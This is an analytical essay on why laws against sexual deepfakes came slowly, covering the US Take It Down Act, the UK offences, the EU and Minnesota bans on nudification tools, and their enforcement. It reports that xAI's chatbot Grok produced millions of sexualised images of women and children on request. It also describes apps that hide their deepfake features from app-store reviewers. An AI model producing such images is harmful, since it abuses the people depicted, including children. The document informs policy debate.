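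The focus on elections encouraged the wrong remedy. A fake speech does harm by fooling people, so a label or a reliable detector helps. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) found that the general measures in 2024 guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, were mostly about this kind of transparency. But many sexual deepfakes already carry a watermark or a "fake" label, and they humiliate the person shown even when viewers know they are fake. The paper cites research in which labelling such videos as fictional did not make people consider them less wrong. Officials could therefore work hard on deepfakes for years without doing much for most of the people harmed by them.

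### Whose harm counted

In work on both real intimate images and deepfakes, the legal scholars Mary Anne Franks, Danielle Citron and Clare McGlynn have argued that the law tends to discount sexual harm to women. Citron told Deeptrace that deepfake sex videos were "terrifying, embarrassing, demeaning, and silencing", and could make it hard for a woman to keep a job or stay online.

Attitudes toward sexual deepfakes could delay a response in two ways. Officials who see a fake video as an embarrassment, or as a lie the victim can deny, will give it low priority. Victims who expect blame or indifference will not report it, so officials will see few cases and conclude that the problem is small.

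*Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) uses the case of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub to show why denial doesn't help. In 2018 someone circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in retaliation for her activism. Few people believed it was real, but she still received a wave of abuse and rape threats.

There is reasonable evidence that victims did not come forward. Ding and Suresh note that many are unwilling to report abuse or deal with the criminal justice system, and that the public often blames victims of deepfake pornography. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims, told The Markup that deepfakes were probably "really underreported", because victims might not know that the law could help them, and sometimes it could not. But she also thinks deepfakes attract less blame than real intimate pictures, since the victim never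 took or shared a picture. If she is right, discounting should have been weaker for deepfakes than for real pictures.

Private victims were also hard for researchers to see. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, which analysed 24,105 sexual deepfakes posted on 4chan over 41 days in early 2026, found that 55.8 per cent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier studies. The paper gives three reasons why such victims escaped notice: they are scattered, their images stay in small circles and the press ignores them. Part of the difference arises because MrDeepFakes, the best-known site in the earlier work, allowed only celebrities as targets, while 4chan has no such rule. The shift towards ordinary people may therefore be smaller than the two percentages suggest, and earlier studies may have missed some private victims.

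The rival explanation is that sexual deepfakes were rare until the tools became easy to use. Under either explanation, we would expect little to happen between 2018 and 2022, so evidence from those years can't show which is right. Political deepfakes are a better test because they were even rarer. If politicians had been waiting for a harm to become common, we would expect them to have ignored fake election videos for even longer than fake pornography, but they held hearings about the election videos.

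A defender of the rarity explanation can reply that it made sense to prepare early because one well-timed fake might swing an election. That is true, but it means legislators were acting on how serious a harm seemed as well as how common it was. They treated a possible harm to voters as more urgent than an actual harm to hundreds of women, which is close to what Franks, Citron and McGlynn allege. Legislators may also have acted out of self-interest. The Brennan Center's *States Take the Lead in Regulating AI in Elections* (2024) describes them as very focused on deepfakes of themselves, although it contrasts this with other threats to democracy.

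Discounting does not easily explain lawmakers' increased interest in 2023, however. Nearly all the victims were still women, and nothing suggests that legislators' views of women changed much in a year. But the abuse had grown and was reaching more kinds of people. Goldberg's firm had represented deepfake victims for about five years, at first mostly celebrities. Then, she said, it became "children doing it to children". She thinks policymakers were more motivated because almost anyone could now be a victim.

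The two explanations are compatible. Discounting may have raised the amount of abuse it took to get lawmakers' attention, and cheap tools then pushed the abuse past that point. If so, lawmakers noticed when they did because the abuse was no longer rare, and discounting added some years to the delay, though this evidence is not enough to tell how many.

### The scandals of 2023 and 2024

A focusing event is a sudden, widely seen incident that moves a known problem up the political agenda. Four are often linked to the laws on sexual deepfakes. In September 2023, girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found out that AI-made nude pictures of them were circulating among local teenagers. The next month, more than two dozen students at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that the same had happened to them. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where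 one was viewed 47 million times before the platform suspended the account that posted it. In August 2024, South Koreans learned of Telegram chat rooms in which members exchanged sexual deepfakes of women and girls they knew.

| Event | Official step that came after it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Almendralejo, September 2023 | Spain's government approves a draft law, June 2024 | 9 months |
| Westfield, October 2023 | New Jersey's governor signs a state law, April 2025 | 18 months |
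| Swift images, January 2024 | Senators introduce the DEFIANCE Act, January 2024 | Days |
| Swift images, January 2024 | President signs the Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 16 months |
| Telegram cases, August 2024 | South Korea's Cabinet approves penalties for possession, October 2024 | 2 months |

The gaps are short compared with the years before them, but the Swift images were only partly responsible for the legislation. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, was introduced in the Senate within days, but other bills already existed. ITIF's *Blame Lawmakers, Not AI, for Failing to Prevent the Fake Explicit Images* pointed out at the time that Representative Joseph Morelle had introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes in May 2023, before any of the four scandals, and that it had nearly two dozen cosponsors from both parties by January 2024.

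State legislatures were also working on AI before the Swift images appeared. PYMNTS's *State-Level AI Legislation Balloons Amid Rise of Deepfakes* reports that they were considering 407 AI bills of all kinds by early February 2024, up from 67 a year earlier, and that more than half dated from January. The Swift images did not spread until late that month, so many of the bills must already have been in preparation. State laws on sexual deepfakes had also begun to spread in 2023, so the scandals can at most have sped up the increase.

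The evidence of cause is stronger in Indiana, where a legislator explained why she acted. Representative Sharon Negele told The Markup that she decided to update the state's criminal code after hearing about a high school teacher whose students had shared deepfake images of her. Prosecutors could not charge the students under the existing law. Negele's bill passed both chambers in early 2024. Similar local cases may well have moved legislators in other states without becoming national news.

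Earlier scandals led to much less. The fake video of Gal Gadot was international news in 2017, and DeepNude's website had 545,162 visits in June 2019, but Congress passed no law in response to either. By 2024 the abuse had reached schools, and bills were waiting for sponsors. Legislators were also among the targets: Ding and Suresh cite 35,545 images of 26 members of Congress. In a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive research firm, 85 per cent of likely voters supported the DEFIANCE Act. A scandal on the scale of the Swift images might have achieved little in 2019, before any of these conditions existed.

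South Korea moved fastest, taking two months, which shows how quickly a focusing event can lead to action when the main law already exists. The government only had to extend its 2020 offence to people who kept the images. In the United States, Congress had to create the federal crime. The SHIELD Act, a bill to do that for real intimate images, first came before Congress in 2016 and still had not passed when the Swift images spread eight years later.

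## Why writing the law took so long

A bill against sexual deepfakes was before the House of Representatives by May 2023. Congress took two more years to make publishing them a federal crime, and platforms then had another year before the removal duty applied. Much of the delay came from bills that lapsed without a final vote and from waiting periods that lawmakers chose. Legal obstacles, the usual explanation, were also real. Old offences did not fit fake images, American free-speech law limited what new ones could punish, and a federal statute known as Section 230 shielded platforms from liability for their users' posts. But England and Wales had neither of the American obstacles and still took more than six years after the first press report to outlaw sharing a sexual deepfake.

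### Where the old offences fell short

From 2015 it was a crime in England and Wales to share a private sexual photograph without consent. Prosecutors had to prove that the person sharing it meant to cause distress, and the offence did not cover pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. So a man who posted a fake nude of a colleague to amuse strangers had probably not committed the offence.

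American statutes had similar gaps. Virginia's 2019 law still required malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, but many people who make sexual deepfakes have other motives. Rosen's *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence* reports survivors' accounts of former partners who wanted control, revenge or sexual gratification, and describes Reddit users asking for fakes of a co-worker or a crush. Such a user may hope the woman never finds out, which makes the act hard to describe as harassment. Rosen also notes that New York's law on spreading intimate images does not cover threats to release them, although an abusive former partner may need only a threat to control someone.

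Laws against sharing also missed people who made an image and kept it. In February 2026 three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make nude images of them and dozens of others, according to *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). One said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account, and that she did not know where the images were. A law against sharing helps her only if someone can prove that he shared the images.

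Congress could have closed part of the gap in 2022, more than four years after the first press report, when it gave victims of non-consensual intimate imagery a right to sue in federal court. The law does not mention altered images, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether the right covers them. Difficult drafting probably does not explain the omission, since New York's statute covers altered images with a short phrase about "digitization".

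### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment protects much false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about receiving military medals, so a legislature cannot safely ban an image just because it is fake. When a law singles out speech for its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is no broader than that interest requires.

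The Take It Down Act deals with this by adding conditions. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the fake online without her consent. They must also show that she had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern, a test that appears to come from First Amendment cases. Finally, they must show that the defendant either intended harm or caused it, so they do not need to prove a wish to harass.

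A reasonable person must also be unable to tell the image from an authentic picture. This requirement excludes cartoons and obvious satire, and a defense lawyer could argue that it also excludes images with a visible "fake" label.

Such conditions need careful drafting, but that does not take years. Virginia's governor signed that state's law about two months after it was introduced, and in 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a state law against sharing real intimate images. The First Amendment therefore explains little of the delay in punishing people who spread sexual deepfakes. It explains more of the delay in regulating platforms and tools, because those rules can also affect what many innocent users say or draw.

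Section 230 of the Communications Act was a more serious obstacle to regulating platforms. It protects online services from some kinds of liability for what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state law. A state could punish the person who uploaded a sexual deepfake but could not reliably force the host to take it down. Only Congress could do that, so the state laws that spread after 2022 created few duties for platforms.

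Congress could have made an exception to Section 230 for intimate images at any time. When it finally required platforms to remove these images, it did not mention Section 230. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the requirement, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies have used Section 230 as a defence against other FTC claims, with mixed success. A platform may well try it here.

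### The Take It Down Act

A federal bill lapses if both chambers have not passed it by the end of a two-year Congress, and its sponsors must then start again. Several deepfake bills lapsed this way. In 2019 Representative Yvette Clarke proposed requiring the makers of deepfakes to watermark them, but neither that bill nor her later versions became law. Representative Joseph Morelle's bill of May 2023 lapsed too. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, passed the Senate without opposition in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

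The Take It Down Act failed in the same way the first time. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024 and the Senate passed it in December, but the House did not vote in time. The second attempt began on 16 January 2025, according to the U.S. Congress's record of the bill, and the President signed it four months later. By then the First Lady also publicly supported it.

The second attempt took four months partly because senators had already worked on the text, so the law required more than four months of work. Still, the Senate had passed a version without opposition in December 2024, and the bill then needed a vote in the House.

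The criminal part of the finished act punishes publishing a sexual deepfake with up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if she is a minor. For minors, prosecutors need not prove lack of consent or actual harm, but they must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if she is a minor. Making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it is not an offence under the act.

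The other part applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. They must let a victim, or someone acting for her, report an image in writing. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies within the 48-hour limit. Email services and internet access providers are exempt.

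The law is still unclear in places, despite years of earlier bills. Congress left "publish" undefined, so it is unclear whether sending a fake to one person in a private message counts. The criminal part distinguishes "digital forgeries" from "intimate visual depictions", but the removal part mentions only the latter. Congress passed the law largely because of deepfakes, but a court could conclude from this wording that platforms have no duty to remove them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The opposite reading seems more likely, since Congress defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

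Some platforms needed time to build a reporting system and train staff, which is the argument for the one-year grace period. The largest platforms already handled copyright complaints through a similar process, and victims had been sending copyright notices to get deepfake videos removed. Congress could have set a shorter deadline for large platforms than for small ones, but it gave them all one year.

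### England and Wales

In June 2019 ministers asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine the offences on intimate images. It consulted in 2021 and reported in July 2022, recommending a basic offence of sharing intimate images, including altered ones, with no need to prove an intent to cause distress. It decided against criminalising people who made an image without sharing it.

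Parliament adopted the sharing offence in the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023. The offence took effect on 31 January 2024, more than four and a half years after ministers asked for the review. The review took about three of those years. It was careful and gave Parliament a coherent set of offences to replace piecemeal ones. But the problem with altered images was plain in 2019, and Parliament could have amended that definition while the commission considered the rest.

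The creation offence took less time, but its route was less direct. In April 2024 the government announced plans to use a criminal justice bill to criminalise making sexual deepfakes. That bill lapsed when the Prime Minister called a general election the next month. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, then introduced her own bill in the House of Lords. Parliament eventually put the offence in section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. The section covers anyone who intentionally creates a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or asks someone else to create one.

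Many British statutes take effect only when ministers set a date, and for section 138 they chose 6 February 2026, nearly eight months after the act became law. Ronson and Grewal (2026), two criminal lawyers, write that the government gave no meaningful justification for the wait. They suspect that ministers hesitated because they wanted Britain to look friendly to AI companies.

That motive is a guess, and an ordinary backlog could also explain part of the wait. But the timing suggests that ministers could have acted sooner. In December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Ministers brought the offence into force about two months later.

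Free speech protections explain little of the British delay. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows proportionate limits to prevent crime and protect other people's rights. Ronson and Grewal think an offence of creating sexual deepfakes is unlikely to cause much difficulty under Article 10, since the offence does not restrict satire or political speech.

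British law on the tools themselves was still incomplete in December 2025, when the government announced that it would also ban nudification tools. The plan did not immediately become law. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, could require platforms to reduce risks and remove illegal images, but it could not order a company to withdraw the feature that made them.

### From punishing users to banning tools

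Punishing users depends on identifying them. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told the Minnesota legislature that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. Ronson and Grewal add that investigators need the company's records to show who typed a request, and that private use may be impossible to detect. Nudification tools are easier to find because their operators advertise them.

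Lawmakers also found the tools harder to ignore once mainstream products included them. The Minnesota evidence includes an estimate that an image-editing feature on a large social media site produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in its first 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Both figures are projections from a study of the feature's output, and "sexualised" is a broader category than nude. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) identifies the tool as Grok.

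The European Union's AI Act of 2024 did not include nudification in its list of prohibited AI practices. Legislators added it in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. According to The Brussels Times (2026), companies may not sell or operate AI systems in the EU that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and using such systems is also prohibited. Companies can be fined €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement.

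An app that promises to undress any woman is a simple case under such a ban. A general image generator is harder, because its developer may have installed filters that some users get around. The law then has to specify how good those safeguards must be. When the EU ban began to apply, the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, with comments open until 8 January 2027. The waiting period of about four months therefore ended, and fines became possible, before developers had final guidance.

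Minnesota's legislature took a stricter approach. Its *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" pictures with it or doing it for them. It also bans advertising such a service. Nudifying means showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that was not in the original picture, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it is theirs. Victims can claim up to three times their losses, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

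The statute has no defence for an operator with reasonable safeguards. If a determined user gets past a filter, a court would have to decide whether the operator "allowed" it. The statute also has no exception for consent, so an app that produced a realistic nude of its own user, at his request, would apparently break the law.

The act exempts software that requires technical skill, which it defines as a substantial use of individual skill and judgment to control the result. This presumably protects ordinary photo-editing software, and it may protect some open-weight models if a user has to set one up and adjust it to get a convincing image. The simple apps built on those models would still fall under the ban. A developer who has published a model's weights also does not obviously "control" the copies, though no court has considered the question yet.

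The bill moved slowly at first. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* (2026) dates the first reading to 26 February 2025, and the committee hearing with the three women came almost a year later. Both chambers then passed the bill in April 2026 with a single vote against. The governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)* describes the act as part of a shift from penalising individuals to restricting tools, and notes that Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators.

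### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota ban

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Its complaint, which CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* quotes, calls the act an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The company says the definition could catch shirtless men and harmless swimwear pictures, the technology news site TechSpot reports. It also calculates that a business whose users made 100,000 unlawful images would owe $50 billion. That figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image, and the statute lets a court impose less.

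The state's main reply is that providing a tool is conduct rather than speech. Its brief cites an appeals court that compared trafficking in devices that break copyright locks to selling lock picks to people who burgle bookshops. The state also argues that Grok's users, who do create images, have different interests from a company that says it forbids nudification.

The state has to satisfy a more lenient test than strict scrutiny if a court finds that the law regulates a product feature, but its position is much weaker if the court finds that the law regulates images because of what they show. xAI can reasonably argue that nobody can tell whether the law has been broken without looking at the picture. The state answers that a rule can require someone to look at content and still be neutral towards it. The state's own press release may not help its case, because it describes the act as banning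 the "publication" of images, which is speech, while the text restricts the tool.

The state also relies on a 2026 appeals ruling that computer code for 3D-printing guns was not expressive. If courts took a similar view of an AI model's parameters, governments could more easily regulate the release of open-weight models.

No court has ruled on the free-speech argument yet. The district judge denied a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case page on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits over state AI laws, the judge's opinion did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

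On 2 October, after the ban had been in force for two months, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit suspended it while xAI appeals. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*, xAI had disputed the finding of delay and said that Grok had "rigorous protections" against such images.

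### Did haste make the laws too broad?

Critics of the Take It Down Act object most to its removal duty. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful image up for more than 48 hours, but the act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) reports the critics' conclusion that platforms will remove too much, including satire, art and journalism. The act's text gives them some support, because the removal part lacks the criminal part's exceptions for matters of public concern and for what a person voluntarily exposed in public.

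Supporters can reply that the duty covers only nudity and sexual content, which probably excludes an ordinary swimsuit photograph, and that the FTC can act only when a platform fails to comply "reasonably". A slower procedure would also hurt victims, because others can copy an image many times in the days it takes to settle a dispute. These arguments are fairly convincing for sexual images of private people, but less so for news photographs that include nudity. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and added an exception for matters of public concern.

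Haste is a less convincing explanation, because legislators had time to add an exception for consent, which would have taken one sentence. Congress had considered related bills for years before it passed this one. Minnesota's bill existed for 14 months before the governor signed it, although most of the work took place in the last three. A bill can sit unread for a year and then be rushed through, so the delay is weak evidence of how carefully anyone wrote the law.

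Waiting periods can help because they let companies challenge a law before it applies. In 2026, Minnesota also banned prediction markets, with the same starting date as its nudification ban. Opponents sued almost immediately, and the court ruled on 27 July, before the law was due to start. The nudification ban had a similar waiting period, but xAI didn't sue until the day of that ruling.

### How much of the delay was chosen

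The table divides the lawmaking delay for five rules into the time lawmakers spent considering the successful proposal, the time spent on bills that lapsed, and the wait between enactment and the rule taking effect. The delay is counted from the first serious official step, which was Morelle's bill in the United States, the request to the Law Commission or the government's announcement in England and Wales, and the bill's introduction in Minnesota. The figures are again accurate to within a month.

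| Rule | Period | Deliberation | Lapsed bills | Grace period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crime of publishing | May 2023 to May 2025 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 24 |
| US removal duty | May 2023 to May 2026 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 36 |
| England and Wales, sharing offence | June 2019 to January 2024 | 52 | 0 | 3 | 55 |
| England and Wales, creation offence | April 2024 to February 2026 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| Minnesota ban on tools | February 2025 to August 2026 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 18 |

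The grace periods were entirely a matter of choice. They account for a third of the delay for the American removal duty and slightly more for the English creation offence. It is less clear whether the delay from lapsed bills was avoidable. House leaders could have scheduled votes in 2024, but an election ended the first English attempt, and some of the drafting in the failed American bills was useful later. If we count both the grace periods and the lapsed bills as avoidable, 32 of the 36 months before the American removal duty were avoidable, but only three of the 55 months before the English sharing offence were. Nearly all of those 55 months went to a review that ministers had asked for and the bill that followed it.

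## From a law in force to an effect on the tools

Since 25 July 2025, websites that show pornography to people in the United Kingdom have had to check that their visitors are adults. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 163 nudification sites that could be opened from the UK on 1 April 2026. Two checked ages, 61 asked visitors only to click "yes" and 100 asked nothing.

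The enforcement delay for that rule was therefore at least eight months, by this formula for the minimum:

E ≥ t(last check) − t(rule in force)

Here t(last check) is the latest date on which someone looked for an effect and found little or none. Age checks are easy to study, because anyone can open a site and see whether it has one. It is much harder to tell whether a criminal law has reduced sexual deepfakes, and the evidence up to early December 2026 does not show that any law has.

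Many of the laws also don't regulate the tools. CBS News pointed this out about the Take It Down Act a month after the President signed it. To reduce the supply of tools, officials have to reach the people who run, host, advertise or sell them.

### Lawsuits, letters and questions

| Date | Who acted | Against whom | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | San Francisco | 16 nudification sites | Lawsuit |
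| June 2025 | Meta | Joy Timeline, an app maker | Lawsuit |
| October 2025 | European Commission | Apple's and Google's app stores | Questions |
| Early 2026 | Ofcom and the UK data protection regulator | X and xAI, over Grok | Investigations |
| March 2026 | Ofcom | Two image-sharing boards | Investigation |
| May 2026 | US Federal Trade Commission | A dozen sites | Letters |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Apple and Google | Cease-and-desist letters |
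| December 2026 | European Commission | Apple, Google and Meta | Questions |

Only the two lawsuits brought the matter to court. San Francisco sued some of the most visited sites of their kind, according to The Verge Today's *Meta lawsuit crushai nudify app ads*. Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI app, which had run more than 87,000 adverts on at least 135 Facebook pages (The Next Web, 2026). About a week later, Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked two more companies, in Hong Kong and mainland China, to the same group of apps. Even if Meta won, a judgment against one company might not bind the others.

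On 10 October 2025 the European Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores how they dealt with the risk of users, including children, downloading nudification apps, according to hirado.hu's *Az Európai Bizottság vizsgálja a kiskorúak védelmére vonatkozó szabályok betartását* (2025). It asked them much the same question nearly 14 months later, on the day the EU ban began to apply, and this time included Google Search and Meta (The Brussels Times lists all four services). The Commission made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They can lead to an investigation and fines, but the Commission stressed that they are neither a finding of breach nor a penalty, as Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos* notes.

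San Francisco's letters of July 2026 were more specific, naming eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). The city gave the companies 28 days to respond and warned of civil penalties, and Apple said it had removed three of the apps (InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*, 2026). The city also claimed in the letters that both companies had known for almost a year that they were processing payments for unlawful purchases.

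In Britain, outsiders can't easily judge how well enforcement is working. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue complains that Ofcom said little about its investigation of the two image boards, and that researchers can't tell whether the regulator is already looking at the sites they find. Parliament has also made it a crime to supply nudification tools, but the act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, too recently to judge its effect.

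### What the app stores still offered

App stores are a good place to look for an effect, because two companies control them and both already prohibited these apps. Several groups searched the stores during 2026.

| Month | Who looked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | Tested apps in both stores | 55 on Google Play, 47 at Apple |
| March | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Common search terms for such apps | Apps easy to find in both stores |
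| April | Tech Transparency Project | Tested the top ten results for seven terms | 20 of 49 on Google Play and 18 of 46 at Apple could undress women |
| June | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Same terms as in March | None |
| September | AI Forensics | Examined the code of disguised apps | 27 live on Google Play |

The Tech Transparency Project is a Washington research group that monitors large technology companies. The January figures come from *TTP Report* (2026), released by Campaign for Accountability, the non-profit that runs the project. They add up to 102, but Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* reports that 38 of the apps were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports that people had downloaded them more than 700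 million times. That total is a poor measure of abuse, since many of the apps also do ordinary photo editing or face swaps.

For its April study, *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project set up new accounts, searched for words such as "nudify" and "face swap", and tested the apps it found on AI-generated pictures of invented women. It counted any app that could show the woman nude or scantily clad. Because it tested only the top results, it measured how easily a searcher would come across such apps, and the drop from 55 to 20 on Google Play does not show that the store had fewer of them. The stores' autocomplete suggestions sometimes made the apps easier to find.

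Publicity did have some effect. Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps after the January report, and in April Apple removed another 15 and Google seven. Two apps that had produced nude images in January produced only bikini pictures by April. The empty results in June suggest that the companies later removed apps that openly advertised undressing.

But that search could find only apps whose makers described them that way. In a working paper, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make fake nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Deleting every app called a "clothes remover" would leave these apps in the stores.

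### Adverts after Meta's crackdown

When Meta sued CrushAI's maker in June 2025, it promised new technology to detect adverts for such apps. American Sunlight, working with Indicator, then found more than 4,000 further adverts, which it reports in *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown*. Meta acted on the whole set only after Indicator asked for comment. The researchers had earlier reported two adverts for the same app through Instagram's reporting system, and Meta removed one.

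Later audits found many more adverts. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted at least 4,431 since 4 December 2025, and Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 since February 2026. In July the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* traced another set to GatherOne, a Chinese agency that Meta authorises to sell its advertising. That set included about 7,600 adverts on 43 Facebook pages, according to International Business Times UK's *Facebook, Instagram Ran Thousands of Ads for AI Apps*.

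The audits' counts can't be added together or taken as evidence of an increase, because the audits overlap in time and each found only adverts that its researchers knew how to search for. Some adverts also led to scams that never delivered a fake nude. The February count is more useful for showing what happened to the adverts. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of them, but by then they had reached millions of people.

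European transparency rules did not help much either. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose who pays for an advert. American Sunlight found that Meta's system accepted "AB" or "111" as an advertiser's business name. For the same apps, Meta's disclosures in Singapore and Taiwan gave accurate business information.

Even a complete ban on these adverts might reduce use only a little. For the ten most visited sites in its sample, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributed 2.7 per cent of visits to display advertising and 3.6 per cent to social media. About 52 per cent came from people who went straight to the site and 25 per cent from unpaid search results. Adverts may lead to more visits than these figures show, because someone who first arrives through one can come back directly. Still, search engines are probably a better target, since Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned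 links to such tools on their first page of results.

### How the tools come back

Developers can get past an app store's review by showing the reviewer a different app. In July 2024, Context's *Deepfake porn tools bypass safeguards to hide in Apple app store* reported on four apps that looked like photo editors in the store while their makers promoted them on Facebook and Instagram as a way to undress women. Apple removed all four when the reporters contacted it.

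Two years later, apps were using the same trick on a larger scale. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches. According to International Business Times Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*, the apps loaded a hidden deepfake service only under certain conditions, such as when the user had installed them through one of the network's adverts. A reviewer who downloaded the same app in the ordinary way would have seen a harmless one. The apps on Google Play had more than 350,000 downloads in total.

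The network's operators also quickly replaced what they lost, at one point registering about 30 new app websites a week. Google had removed most of the apps before journalists contacted it, Apple removed 19 afterwards, and Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages. By then the network had apparently been publishing apps for about a year.

Digital Trends' *Apple is tightening App Store rules* reports that in October 2026 Apple changed its guidelines to name AI-made intimate images and to make clear that developers may not add such features after review. Both already broke Apple's rules. Even a private company with full control of its store took 27 months after the Context report to respond explicitly to a trick that reporters had described in public. A clearer rule may speed up removals, but reviewers still have to find the hidden feature.

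Websites return in other ways. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue closely examined the 28 busiest sites in its sample of 181 and found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator. If a host closes one site in such a group, visitors can move to another. The owner's identity was hidden in the registration records of 80 per cent of the full sample. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service chose Estonian law. Bots on the messaging app Telegram often come with instructions for what to do after a removal, sometimes with a link to a backup.

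The sites share some suppliers. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, served 58 per cent of the sites, and another 16 per cent used the hosting company Vercel. According to the institute, nothing suggests that these companies know about the abuse. A few firms could disrupt much of the trade at once, but they would have to act together and keep at it, because the operators use standard software that they can quickly move elsewhere.

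### Grok

The quickest response to sexual deepfakes was to those made by Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. From the last days of December 2025, many users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress or degrade the women. Grok posted the results in reply, where the woman and her followers could see them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 requests to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them between the end of December and 11 January.

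*From Celebrities to Anyone* also cites the estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, which is about 190 a minute. The estimated 23,000 images of children amount to one every 41 seconds. Many of the requests were for bikinis or transparent clothes, so the number of fully nude images must be lower than 3 million.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, a weak remedy because anyone willing to pay could keep using it. On 14 January, 23 days before Britain's offence of creating a sexual deepfake came into force, X added safeguards against edits that undress people. It took less than two weeks to impose a first restriction and a little more than two weeks to impose a serious one.

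The safeguards seem to have worked on X. Users still posted more than 33,000 such requests in February and more than 15,000 in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Grok's own phone apps also refused to undress anyone when the Tech Transparency Project tested them for its April study. But images from December were still on the platform in late March.

xAI's model also served other companies' apps. One of these, which the April study found in Apple's store, sent uploaded photographs to xAI and returned a picture of a woman naked from the waist up. Its developer said they had no idea that Grok could produce such images, and tightened the settings. The company had fixed its own chatbot and left at least one other way to reach the same model.

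Official proceedings were much slower. The European Union had opened an investigation into X by 26 January, and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, announced one in February alongside Ofcom's. In July 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue described the British investigations as a positive starting point and reported no outcome. In the United States, xAI won a suspension of Minnesota's ban while it appeals. Apple and Google were still offering Grok on 3 December, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026).

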